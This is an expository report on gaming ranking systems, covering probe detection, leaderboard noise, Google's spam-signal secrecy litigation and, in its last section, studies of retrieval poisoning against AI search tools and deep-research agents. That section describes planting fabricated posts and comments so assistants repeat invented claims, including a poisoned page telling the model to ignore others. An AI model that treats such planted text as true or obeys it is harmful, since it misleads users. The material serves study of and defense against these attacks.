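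The trade-off depends heavily on what ordinary customers send. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added stills from fixed cameras to the usual unrelated pictures. These stills look alike because the background hardly changes. Blacklight's false positive rate rose to an average of 31% on one set of pictures and 42% on another. When they adjusted Blacklight to avoid false positives, it caught only 67% and 54% of the probes.

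Once their own detector has found a group of similar pictures, it also checks whether the classifier's confidence in the original label shows a trend over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on the previous answers, so her results tend to drift toward the wrong label, while those for camera stills vary without a trend. With this test, the average false positive rate was zero on one set of pictures and 6% on the other, and the detector still caught nearly all the probes.

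*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also looks at whole series of queries. Its system links each query to the most similar earlier ones, so that a series of probes forms a branching tree. Attacks that learn from refusals succeeded only 4% of the time against this system, compared with 78% against Blacklight. Both results are encouraging, but these tests used attacks from work on older detectors, and Blacklight also looked almost unbeatable until researchers designed attacks against it.

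Similar queries are much weaker evidence of probing in web search, where thousands of people type "running shoes" every day. The shop owner's queries would look like everyone else's. But she also edits her page, checks its position and edits it again, so a search engine could look for this pattern by comparing its records of queries and page changes. Even this pattern would not prove manipulation, because honest publishers also check their position after improving a page.

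### How much repeated feedback reveals

An operator that can't reliably recognize probes can try to make every answer less informative. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what people can learn from a data set when they choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. It began with the problem that scientists who keep testing new ideas on the same data eventually find patterns that exist only in those data.

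Suppose a competition has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the organizer tells entrants what share they got right. An entrant who knows nothing and answers at random will usually score within about half a percentage point of 50%. She submits 1,000 random sets of answers and reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that each set is right at least half the time. If she then takes the majority answer to each question, she will get about 60% right. With 10,000 random sets, she would get about 79% right, but she would still get only about half of any new questions right.

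Her advantage over chance grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of secret answers. Exact scores therefore become misleading once k is a sizable fraction of n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed that an organizer can safely answer many more questions by adding carefully chosen noise. Later work raised the number to roughly n², which in this example is 100 million instead of 10,000. These figures omit constants that depend on how accurate the answers must be, so the safe number in practice can be far lower.

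The square seems to come from the way noise averages out. One secret answer changes the score by only 1/n, and detecting a change that small takes a number of observations proportional to n². In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that no practical method can accurately answer many more than on the order of n² general questions. By contrast, if everyone had to choose their questions in advance, the number the organizer could answer accurately would grow exponentially with n.

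A competition's leaderboard needs to show only each entrant's best score, so it doesn't have to answer general questions. The method in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this by showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the entrant who submits random answers would see the same number almost every time. An entrant who climbed from 50% to 100% would see at most 50 improvements, however many answers she submitted. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error grows extremely slowly, in proportion to the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

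### What carries over to source selection

These methods suit an operator with a hidden sample, such as a set of test questions for judging suppliers' products. A larger sample, noisier scores and a minimum margin for reporting progress all make it harder for suppliers to tailor their products to the sample. The n² limit applies to everyone's questions combined, so Sybil accounts don't get around it. The Ladder is more vulnerable because it keeps a separate best score for each entrant, so a new account would start afresh.

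But the theory only ensures that a score on the hidden sample is close to the score on new data. Adaptive data analysis therefore protects against people who exploit accidents in the sample, but not those who exploit a flaw in the rule. For example, if stuffing a page with keywords gives it an undeserved high rank on every query, the trick will work equally well on hidden and new queries, and the noisy score will accurately reflect that.

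Search engines also have less freedom than competitions to withhold feedback. A competition publishes scores mainly for the entrants, so it can leave out small improvements without harming anyone else. A search engine shows its ranking to people who want the best page now. If it moved a page only after a large improvement, it would hide progress from manipulators but also give searchers an outdated list.

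### Delayed and misleading rankings

A temporary delay does less damage. *Ranking documents*, a patent Google received in 2012 for an invention by its engineer Ross Koningstein, describes such a delay. When a change to a page, such as new text or links, would alter its position, the search engine follows a "rank transition function" for a while instead of moving the page immediately. The page might stay where it is, rise slowly, move at random or fall before it reaches its new position.

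This confuses someone trying to learn from the result. If the shop owner adds keywords and her page falls, she may remove them because she thinks they hurt. If nothing happens, she may add more. The patent proposes watching for such reactions, because they can help identify people trying to manipulate the ranking.

Suppose each change takes 30 days to settle. An owner who tests one change at a time can test 12 a year, while someone with 50 similar pages can test 600. But more pages don't help when each test depends on the result of the last. The manipulator who found the one influential page among 1,000 needed about ten rounds, because she used each result to choose which half to search next. With a 30-day delay, she would need about ten months. Delay works best against adaptive manipulators and does little to stop people who can run all their tests at once.

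The delay also affects honest publishers. If a medical site corrects a wrong dose, a worse page could stay ranked above it for a month. An honest owner whose page falls after a correction might also undo the correction and so look like a manipulator. Google could limit these harms by delaying only suspicious changes, but it would then again have to distinguish those from honest ones. The patent shows that Google considered the idea but doesn't establish whether Google has ever used it.

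### Google's fight with the scrapers

Google has openly tried to stop companies from scraping its results (collecting them automatically). Battelle (2026), in *Who Owns Search Results?*, describes small firms that build databases of Google results and sell them widely, even though Google's policies forbid bulk collection. Much of this business is legitimate, since companies want to know how they appear in search. But a firm that reports a shop's position every day also supplies the feedback for a probe-and-adjust loop.

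In January 2025 Google began requiring visitors' browsers to run JavaScript, the programming language of most web pages, before showing them search results. This makes simple scraping programs fail and gives Google more chances to recognize automated visitors. In September 2025 Google stopped supporting a setting that put 100 results on one page, so a firm that tracks the top 100 now needs about ten requests instead of one. That makes broad tracking more expensive but hardly affects a shop already in the top ten.

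Google also sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi disguises its automated searches as those of ordinary users and sells the results to customers such as Nvidia and Uber.

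In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi because Google had not plausibly shown that its anti-scraping system acted with the copyright owners' authority (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). Southern (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, concluded that blocking scrapers from public search results doesn't by itself make getting around the block a copyright violation.

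Google tried again in August with an amended complaint that added the terms of its content licenses (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). It also dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps results (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). On November 9 the judge dismissed what remained but gave Google 21 days to amend the complaint (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). The rulings don't prevent Google from blocking scrapers, but they make it harder to use this law against companies that find a way around the blocks.

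### Learning from other people's queries

Even a perfect limit on each person's queries doesn't stop people from buying results from someone else. Suppose 100 shoe shops want the results for "running shoes" every day. A data company can search once a day and sell the results to all of them, so each shop pays a hundredth of the cost of the search and uses none of its own allowance.

A shop owner may not need to buy anything, because Google's free Search Console tells website owners the average position of their pages in searches by real people. If 400 people a day see her page in the results for "running shoes", she can get the equivalent of 784 observations in two days without making any queries. Google could make these reports less precise, but she would still notice whether more customers were arriving from Google.

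None of this activity looks like probing, because the searches come from ordinary people who want shoes. A detector would find no suspicious series of searches, and identity checks would only confirm that the searchers are real. As long as the search engine shows its ranking to the public, it can't hide the effect of a page change from the page's owner.

Limits on probing are more useful when each answer goes to one person and affects only that person's case. A bank can restrict each customer to one application a month, and a customer can't tell from someone else's result whether her own application would succeed. But applicants can still learn the rule by comparing many results, as the simulated borrowers did, so the limit slows them down only if they have few people to compare with.

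## Secret ranking signals in web search: the arguments and the evidence

A search engine's results show where it ranks a page, but it can keep the reasons secret. Google calculates many measurements, called signals, for each page and keeps most of the details secret. One signal is a spam score, Google's estimate of how likely the page is to be spam. An American court has ordered Google to share these scores with competitors, and in fighting the order Google has had to explain why it thinks secrecy protects searchers.

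### Google's case for obscurity

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. In January 2026, Google asked him to suspend parts of his remedy while it appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes a supporting affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," she wrote, because outside knowledge of a spam signal "eliminates the value" of it.

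Reid's main example is a common trick in which spammers buy or hack a legitimate website and replace its content with spam. With Google's scores, they could pick out the pages that Google considers low-risk. She expects spammers to get the scores from competitors through leaks or break-ins, because the data are so valuable. Google also told the court that if it handed over its trade secrets, it could not recover them even if it then won its appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026).

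"Eliminates" is too strong, at least for ranking signals in general, because a signal can apparently keep some value long after it becomes public. Google's founders described PageRank, which rates a page by the links pointing to it, in a public paper in 1998. Website owners have bought links to raise their PageRank ever since, as Google complained to the British competition regulator in its *Annex 1* (2026). Yet PageRank still contributes to Google's measure of quality, according to the US Department of Justice's trial exhibit *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

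Links from other pages probably count for less in Google's quality score than they used to. The same exhibit describes how advertisers built "content farms", huge sites full of useless pages, when Google judged a page's quality partly by how many others linked to it. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. PPC Land reports that Google's own expert witness said most of the quality score now comes from the page itself.

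### What the court ordered Google to share

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to provide six items for every page in its web index:

- an identifying number, with a note of any duplicates
- the page's address
- when Google first saw it
- when Google last visited it
- its spam score
- a flag for the type of device

Google must also share, at least twice, records of what people searched for, what they saw and what they clicked. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or ranking signals along with them.

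The data go only to "qualified competitors". These companies must have a plan to compete in search or search advertising, meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and apply again each year. Their license forbids them to sell the data or pass them on without permission. A committee of five experts may study Google's source code, but its members must keep what they learn confidential, and they can't work for Google or a competitor until a year after they leave.

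The court also limited how long the scores would stay useful by giving each competitor a single snapshot of the index instead of the regular updates the plaintiffs wanted. Mehta's opinion, which Picker (2025) reprints in *Antitrust*, compares this data set to one that Google once shared with Yahoo Japan under a business agreement. That suggests Google could accept the risk with one partner it had chosen, though thieves would have more targets if several rivals chosen by the government held the data.

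Competitors may also show Google's search results to some of their own users for up to five years. The plaintiffs wanted to let them send made-up queries too, to see how Google responds, but the judgment covers only queries from real people, which in effect limits probing. According to the notes of his call, Nayak argued that even a few hundred queries and their results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. The call was with Google's own expert witness, so Google had an interest in making its system sound easy to copy. But if Nayak is right, those signals aren't well hidden from spammers either, because anyone can collect a few hundred results by hand.

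Google's appeal is still pending. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February that the Justice Department and a group of states are appealing too. They want the court to reconsider a ban on Google's payments for being the default search engine on phones and browsers. On May 7 Mehta declined to suspend the data sharing because it was still months away and nobody yet had a concrete idea of the harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask for a suspension again.

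Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, still listed the argument as unscheduled. In it, the department defends the data sharing partly by arguing that Google need not hand over data that are largely a product of its engineering. A spam score seems to be such a product, but the opinion evidently places all six listed items outside that category.

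### What a leaked spam score would be worth

Suppose a spammer can buy abandoned websites for $2,000 each. She earns $5,000 from a site if Google trusts it, before Google catches her, and nothing if it doesn't. If Google trusts one site in four and she can't tell which, she has to buy four on average to get one that works, which costs $8,000, so she loses money. With the leaked scores, she would buy only trusted sites and make a profit of $3,000 on each.

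But she may already be able to tell a good deal about a site from its links and its pages' rankings. If she can pick a trusted site 80% of the time, each one that works costs her $2,500 on average, and she makes a profit without the scores. The leak would then save her only $500 a site. Reid's argument therefore depends on how well spammers can already guess Google's scores, which outsiders cannot check.

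They can guess very well for prominent sites. Google's submission to the British regulator quotes a co-founder of The Savings Group, a marketing company that places coupon pages on publishers' websites. He said publicly in 2023 that these pages soon rank highly because publishers' sites have so much authority. Anyone can work out that Google trusts a national newspaper without seeing a leaked score. The scores would be more useful for choosing among thousands of obscure sites, such as those of defunct clubs and small businesses.

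The risk of a leak also grows with the number of companies that hold the data. If five competitors each had a 2% chance of a breach in any year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% in the first year and 40% within five years. By then the snapshot would be old, and Google could have recalculated its scores. Google could also recheck any site whose content suddenly changed, which would catch some buyers and hackers whether or not they had seen the scores.

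### When disclosure leads to gaming

The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg made the opposing case in a 2019 article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. Most scoring systems rely on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what the operator really wants to know. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to gaming only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the proxy is only loosely tied to the real goal, people can change it easily, and the change earns them a result they don't deserve.

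In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) don't count as gaming either genuine improvement or steps people take to avoid an unjustified rejection.

Their test gives different answers for different search signals:

| What Google discloses | How closely is it tied to quality? | Can owners change it cheaply? | Does the change mislead Google? |
|---|---|---|---|
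| That it counts links, and how | Loosely | Yes, by buying links | Yes |
| Every page's spam score | Probably closely, on average | Not directly, but they can buy or hack a page with a good score | Yes, until Google rescores the page |
| That it favors pages that work well on phones | Closely, for people searching on phones | No, they usually have to rebuild the page | No |

A link count fails the test, but site owners already know that links matter. The remaining secrets are how many a page needs and which ones Google ignores. Suppose links cost $50 each and a shop needs 40 of them to overtake a rival. If the owner knew that number, she would spend $2,000. If she doesn't know it, she can buy ten at a time and check her position after each purchase until she overtakes the rival. She still spends $2,000, but secrecy makes her wait for Google to respond to each of the four purchases. She also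 loses whatever she spends on links that Google ignores.

The preference for mobile-friendly pages passes this test. According to Nayak's notes, as phones became more popular, Google told website developers that it would rank such pages highly in searches from phones. It also gave them a tool to make their pages load faster. Some owners no doubt did the minimum, but a page that works on a phone is better for people using phones, whatever the owner's motive.

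The spam score is harder to classify because Google calculates it and owners can't edit it directly. A full list of scores is dangerous mainly because it identifies targets. Telling each owner only her own score would avoid that problem and alert an honest owner whose site had been hacked or misjudged. But a spammer could then keep editing her page and checking the score until it improved, without waiting for her ranking to change. A warning only when a page has a seriously bad score would help the honest owner almost as much and give the spammer much less information.

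### Whose interest does secrecy serve?

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg focus on the operators of a system rather than the people who game it. They treat operators as agents of the public who also have their own interests. An operator that claims to need secrecy to prevent gaming may be right, but it may also be hiding bias, poor work or self-serving choices. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that courts and regulators shouldn't accept such claims at face value.

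Google's position clearly calls for this kind of caution. In her affidavit, Reid warns of spam, but she also says that the data would help competitors and cost Google money. Both concerns may be valid, but a court that has just found an illegal monopoly has particular reason to ask how much of the case for secrecy rests on the harm to searchers.

In 2019, Google employee Gary Illyes called theories that the company ranks pages by click rates and similar measures "generally made up crap," according to Hobo Web's *The Google Content Warehouse API Leak Decoded* (2025). But Nayak's notes describe a signal called Navboost, which measures how often people click on a page for a given query, and they describe clicks as easy to manipulate. Illyes's remark may have discouraged some people from faking clicks, but it may also have misled honest publishers about how Google judged their pages, and nobody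 outside the company could check it while Navboost was secret.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that operators disclose their error patterns, which they say carries no risk of gaming. If a pattern looked suspicious, the operator would have to explain it or reveal more. For example, if a regulator sampled 500 honest sites run by large publishers and 500 run by small ones, and found that Google had wrongly treated five of the large publishers' sites and 30 of the small publishers' sites as spam, Google would have to explain why it misjudged small publishers' sites six times as often.

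These figures would not help spammers much. Spammers might learn that Google is more lenient toward large sites, but the coupon companies had already worked that out. The greater difficulty is deciding which sites are honest. A lender can eventually see who repaid, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a page full of affiliate links is spam. The regulator would need its own reviewers, and Google could dispute their judgments.

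Cofone and Strandburg also want disclosure to vary with the audience. People subject to a decision could use information to improve or to game the system, competitors could use it to copy or to innovate, and the public needs it to judge whether the system works well. They argue that even where the risk of gaming is real, an operator can usually disclose its main design choices and what data it trained the system on. Mehta's judgment similarly gives competitors data and lets the expert committee inspect the code, while spammers are supposed to get nothing. Reid objects that information given to one audience may reach others.

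### Leaks as natural experiments

If knowledge of signals really destroys their value, manipulation should have risen after large disclosures. There have been several in recent years.

In March 2024 an automated program accidentally published internal Google documents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Hobo Web, the documents described 14,014 attributes that Google's systems can store, including a measure of a site's authority and counts of "good" and "bad" clicks. Google removed the documents on May 7, but marketing specialists who had copies publicized them on May 27. Google warned people not to draw conclusions from information that was out of context, outdated or incomplete. The documents didn't show how much each attribute counts or whether Google still used it. According to another trial exhibit, also quoted by Hobo Web, the documents left out the "curves and thresholds".

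A search consultant writing on Hobo Web points to a tracking service that recorded unusually large movements in Google's rankings after the leak. He guesses that Google changed its weights to prevent manipulation. The service's data can't confirm this, because they show how much rankings move, not why they move or how many of the pages are manipulated. He also thinks the leak confirmed that honest, high-quality work is rewarded. If so, the leak might even have persuaded some site owners to stop cheating. It isn't clear that anyone has counted manipulated pages before and after the leak.

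The count would also be hard to interpret. Google announced several new spam policies in March 2024 and gave websites two months to comply with one of them, so enforcement of that policy began at about the time the leak became public. A fall in spam could be due to the new policies, and a rise might have been larger without them. There may also be no clean "before" period, because Hobo Web cites a developer who found the same material in Google's public code libraries from 2022.

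In January 2023, someone posted a large collection of source code from Yandex, Russia's biggest search engine, including a list of about 1,900 ranking factors and numerical weights for some of them. Yandex confirmed that the code was real but said it differed from the version in use. Search marketers quickly published guides to the factors, mostly hoping to learn about Google. The guides show that marketers valued the information, but not that anyone used it to manipulate Yandex successfully.

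On March 31, 2023, X, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code, which ranked posts by predicting how people would react to them. In the published weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted report counted heavily against a post. These details are risky to publish by Cofone and Strandburg's test, because provoking replies is easy and has little to do with quality. The company withheld its trained models, along with code that it said would help bad actors.

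A public catalog of software vulnerabilities soon added an entry for the code. It describes how groups of accounts could reduce someone's reach by blocking, muting and reporting them together. According to the entry, people did this in March and April 2023. This is evidence of manipulation, but the code was public for only the last day of March, so at least some of the manipulation probably began before the release. People had organized mass reporting campaigns for years without seeing the code. Publishing it may have shown them how well these campaigns worked, but also let outsiders point out the flaw.

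The disclosures differ in ways that make them hard to compare:

| Disclosure | What became public | What stayed hidden | What else was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, 2023 | Ranking factors and some weights | The version then in use | Yandex could revise its formula at any time |
| X, 2023 | Much of the code and the weights for reactions | Trained models and some defenses | New owner, large staff cuts, paid accounts with greater reach |
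| Google, 2024 | Names of stored attributes | Weights, thresholds and which attributes were in use | New spam policies |
| Google trial exhibits, 2023–2025 | The purpose of some signals | Redacted details | The 2024 leak and new spam policies |

Some of what the trial revealed may discourage manipulation. According to Nayak's notes, Navboost uses the latest 13 months of clicks. Suppose a shop buys enough fake clicks to double its usual number for one week. If Google counts all 13 months equally, this adds less than 2% to the shop's total. An owner who knows this can see that a short burst is probably a waste of money, although a patient manipulator would learn that she has to keep buying clicks.

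A better study would compare tricks that a leak exposed with tricks that it didn't. Suppose researchers check the top ten results for thousands of queries. Before the leak, 2% of the pages use an exposed trick and 2% use an unexposed one. A year later, the figures are 3% and 2.8%. The leak probably accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of the increase in the exposed trick, because use of the unexposed trick rose by 0.8 points over the same period. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed trick alone would attribute the full one-point increase to the leak.

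Even this comparison could mislead. If spammers switched from the unexposed trick to the exposed one, the difference would overstate the growth in manipulation. If the leak taught them to hide their work better, the researchers would miss some of it. Google could do such a study better than anyone else because it has the past rankings and spam reports, but it also has a stake in the result.

### How the law divides ranking information

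The European Union's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. Search engines don't have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

That exception fits the three examples fairly well. A search engine could hardly use it to avoid saying that links matter or that it favors mobile-friendly pages, but it could probably refuse to publish every page's spam score. "Reasonable certainty" is a higher standard than the possibility of a leak. The regulation may not last in its present form, because the European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, arguing in part that newer laws overlap with it.

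The EU's Digital Services Act gives the public, regulators and researchers different levels of access to information about platforms and search engines. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems to the public. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also undergo annual independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators on request. Researchers vetted by regulators can apply for data to study risks to society. A company can ask for changes to a data request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

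Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed a "fair ranking" requirement for Google in January 2026. According to Google's summary, the proposal would require objective rankings free of discrimination, mandate transparency, prevent distortion, and give businesses a way to complain. The regulator was concerned that Google sometimes changed its policies without enough regard for the effects on others. One example was its policy against "site reputation abuse", which had reduced some publishers' traffic and revenue.

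The Savings Group's co-founder was describing site reputation abuse. Google gives pages some credit for the reputation of the whole site, so a coupon company can pay a newspaper to host its pages and outrank an independent coupon site with equally good offers. Google says it received more than 1,000 complaints from users before it banned the practice in 2024. It demotes only the hosted section of the newspaper's site.

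In its response of February 25, 2026, Google argued mainly that the policy is fair because it applies equally to all sites and makes pages rank on their own merits. It quoted the EU regulation, under which the rules should not impair a search engine's ability "to act against bad faith manipulation of ranking". It also pointed out that it had announced the policy in advance, published examples, notified the owners of affected sites and let them appeal.

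Google's openness about this policy is compatible with Reid's affidavit, because a company can publish what it forbids while hiding how it detects violations. But it also shows that Google can disclose a good deal about its fight against spam while continuing to fight it. A publisher who reads the policy can comply by ending the coupon deal, or try to pass the coupons off as its own work. Writing its own coupon pages would take effort, and relabeling the existing ones would still leave evidence for Google to find.

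Google cites the product-review site HouseFresh as proof that the policy works. HouseFresh lost much of its traffic in late 2023, when sites engaged in the abuse outranked it, and recovered after enforcement began. One site selected by Google can't establish the policy's overall effect, especially since Google was also changing its rankings in other ways. But the case illustrates why publishers want an outside check. For months, a site that Google considers good ranked below pages that Google considers manipulative, and its owners couldn't see which signals were responsible.

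## AI systems that answer from retrieved pages

Search engine users who distrust the top result can click on the next one, but people who ask an AI system a question usually read a single answer, based on pages the system has already chosen. A manipulator who gets a claim onto one of those pages can get it into the answer.

### Three hurdles for a manipulator

Most of these systems work in four steps:

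1. They turn the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks up the queries in its index and returns matching pages.
3. A ranking program keeps the pages that seem most relevant and credible.
4. A language model reads those pages, or short extracts from them, and writes an answer that cites some of them.

A manipulator has to get a page into the index, get the system to retrieve it, and get the model to treat its content as true. Planting text for this purpose is called retrieval poisoning.

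An attacker's first step, publishing a post on a site that AI systems cite, is often easy. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 websites, most of which AI systems often cite. Opening an account and posting were both fairly easy on 15 of the sites, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or had no noticeable delay.

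The second hurdle depends on where she publishes. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of the citations from the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, owned by the search company Baidu. They then published matching articles on sites the tools cited often and sites they rarely or never cited. The tools picked up the article on the often-cited site first in all five comparisons. In one comparison, the other site was a self-hosted blog, which got no citations within a week even after 40 posts.

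The third hurdle is separate because a model can cite a page without repeating its claims. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the tools often cited articles about an invented keyboard but rarely repeated the invented facts about it.

### Asking before and after

Firms now sell influence over AI answers under the name generative engine optimization. Beijing Youth Daily describes their routine in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (roughly, "The information contest behind an AI recommendation", 2026). The firm and its client first agree on which AI systems and questions to target. The firm asks the questions and confirms that the client's brand doesn't come up. It then publishes articles and asks again. If the answers now mention the brand in the desired way, the firm has met the basic terms of the job. Firms also try different wordings of each question and adjust the articles until the brand appears consistently.

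Some companies sell the shop owner's probe-and-adjust loop as a service. Liu and colleagues found 13 of them, most of which advertise that they monitor AI answers. Entry prices in the English-speaking market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

The researchers also paid a cheaper vendor in China $14 to promote an imaging technique they had made up. Twenty-eight minutes after the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. One purchase doesn't show how often such orders succeed, but these posts cost only about a dollar each.

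### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu and colleagues' main experiment tested what an ordinary person could do with new accounts and without paying anyone. In April 2026 they published articles on three topics, each on nine websites that the tools often cited. The topics were the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an engineering method that doesn't exist; whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years; and the invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They then asked the ten tools about each topic every day for a week.

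| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns count each tool's answers only from the day it first cited an article on the topic. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles.

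Competition from other pages probably explains the difference. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but many pages offer opinions about programmers' jobs or review real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other ways, so they can't isolate the cause.

A follow-up suggests that planted articles often succeed when no other pages compete with them. The researchers invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and published only three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one tool's answers, and the typical topic reached about half of the tools. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name. DeepSeek didn't cite any of the articles in either experiment.

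These results matter most for new products, whose makers can write nearly everything published about them online. They apply less to questions such as "which road bike should I buy?", where many real brands compete.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a paid network of 1,985 accounts that had published about 466,000 promotional articles on three Chinese websites. They then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the shopping questions the articles targeted. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if every page naming the relevant client is counted, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage.

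In a larger set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. This doesn't prove that the articles worked, because some clients also have independent coverage. Clients who had published more articles were no more likely to appear in the answers, so some clients may be getting little for their money.

### One comment on a popular page

A manipulator doesn't need her own page if she can write on one that AI systems already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, AI systems that break a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. When the researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics, the agents repeatedly retrieved the same Reddit threads and YouTube pages. One agent retrieved the same video page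 for 11 different product-comparison questions.

The researchers used three open-source agents and changed the search results before the agents received them, to avoid posting anything false on the real web. For each topic, they picked the most frequently retrieved page that the public can write on. They then added about 13 words to its search extract, such as a recommendation for an Austin restaurant that doesn't exist.

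| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% |

An extract has only about 25 words, so the added text stood out. In a harder test, the researchers added a longer passage to the end of three full discussion threads. The passage made up less than 4% of everything the agent retrieved, but the reports still named the invented item in 18–31% of runs.

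The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and Zhang and colleagues could not ethically attack commercial systems. Those systems also differ widely in what they cite. Pages open to public contributions made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

### Why it is hard to stop this at the source

Google's spam policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and Google can rank pages that break the rules lower or remove them. The policy also bans automated queries for checking rankings, which many firms would need for testing at scale. Southern (2026) reported the change in June in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* and cited the Cornell Tech paper as a reason to doubt that Google can enforce it.

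One difficulty is that nobody controls every step between a planted post and an AI answer. If someone plants a recommendation in a Reddit thread, Google can demote the thread, but that also buries the honest comments. Reddit's moderators can delete the planted comment, but they don't see the AI answers that rely on it. Deletion may also take time to affect those answers. After Liu and colleagues removed their articles, Doubao kept citing them for at least four days.

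Zhang and colleagues tried three defenses that an AI company could use on its own:

- **Blocking sites that anyone can write on.** This stops the attack on those sites, but also removes about one source in six. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes reports worse, although their own measure of quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the measure misses the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurants and less so for drug doses, so a company could reasonably block these sites for some topics only.
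- **Screening text for signs of an attack.** Older attacks often used garbled text, which is easy to detect. The planted sentences here were more fluent than real comments, so a filter for odd text would tend to throw out the real ones.
- **Looking for odd reports.** A manipulated report differed from the clean report on the same question less than two clean reports on the same topic differed from each other, because the attack changed only a sentence or so.

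Manipulators also adapt to enforcement. In March 2026, Chinese national television exposed a firm that had used ranked lists of brands to get AI systems to recommend a nonexistent product. Tang and colleagues found that the share of the network's articles on its main website with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts posting each month didn't fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues can't rule out that the titles changed because clients had started asking for something else.

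### One vote for each page

If an AI company can't keep poisoned pages out, it can limit how much each one affects the answer. Suppose someone asks how much a running shoe weighs, and the system retrieves ten pages. Eight correctly list 250 grams, and two poisoned pages list 190. A model that reads all ten together might give either figure, especially if a poisoned page also contains an instruction to ignore the others. If the model instead answers from each page separately, a poisoned page can affect only the answer drawn from it. The system then chooses the most common answer, which is 250 grams by eight votes to two.

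If six of the ten pages are poisoned, 190 grams wins the vote six to four, and a fairer count of the same pages won't help. Picking five of the ten pages at random won't help either, because the manipulator would still have a majority 74% of the time.

The margin also depends on how many honest pages answer the question. If only three of the eight mention the shoe's weight, two poisoned pages would still lose by three votes to two, but four would win. For the Cactus Gravity Protocol there are no honest pages, so the manipulator wins every vote.

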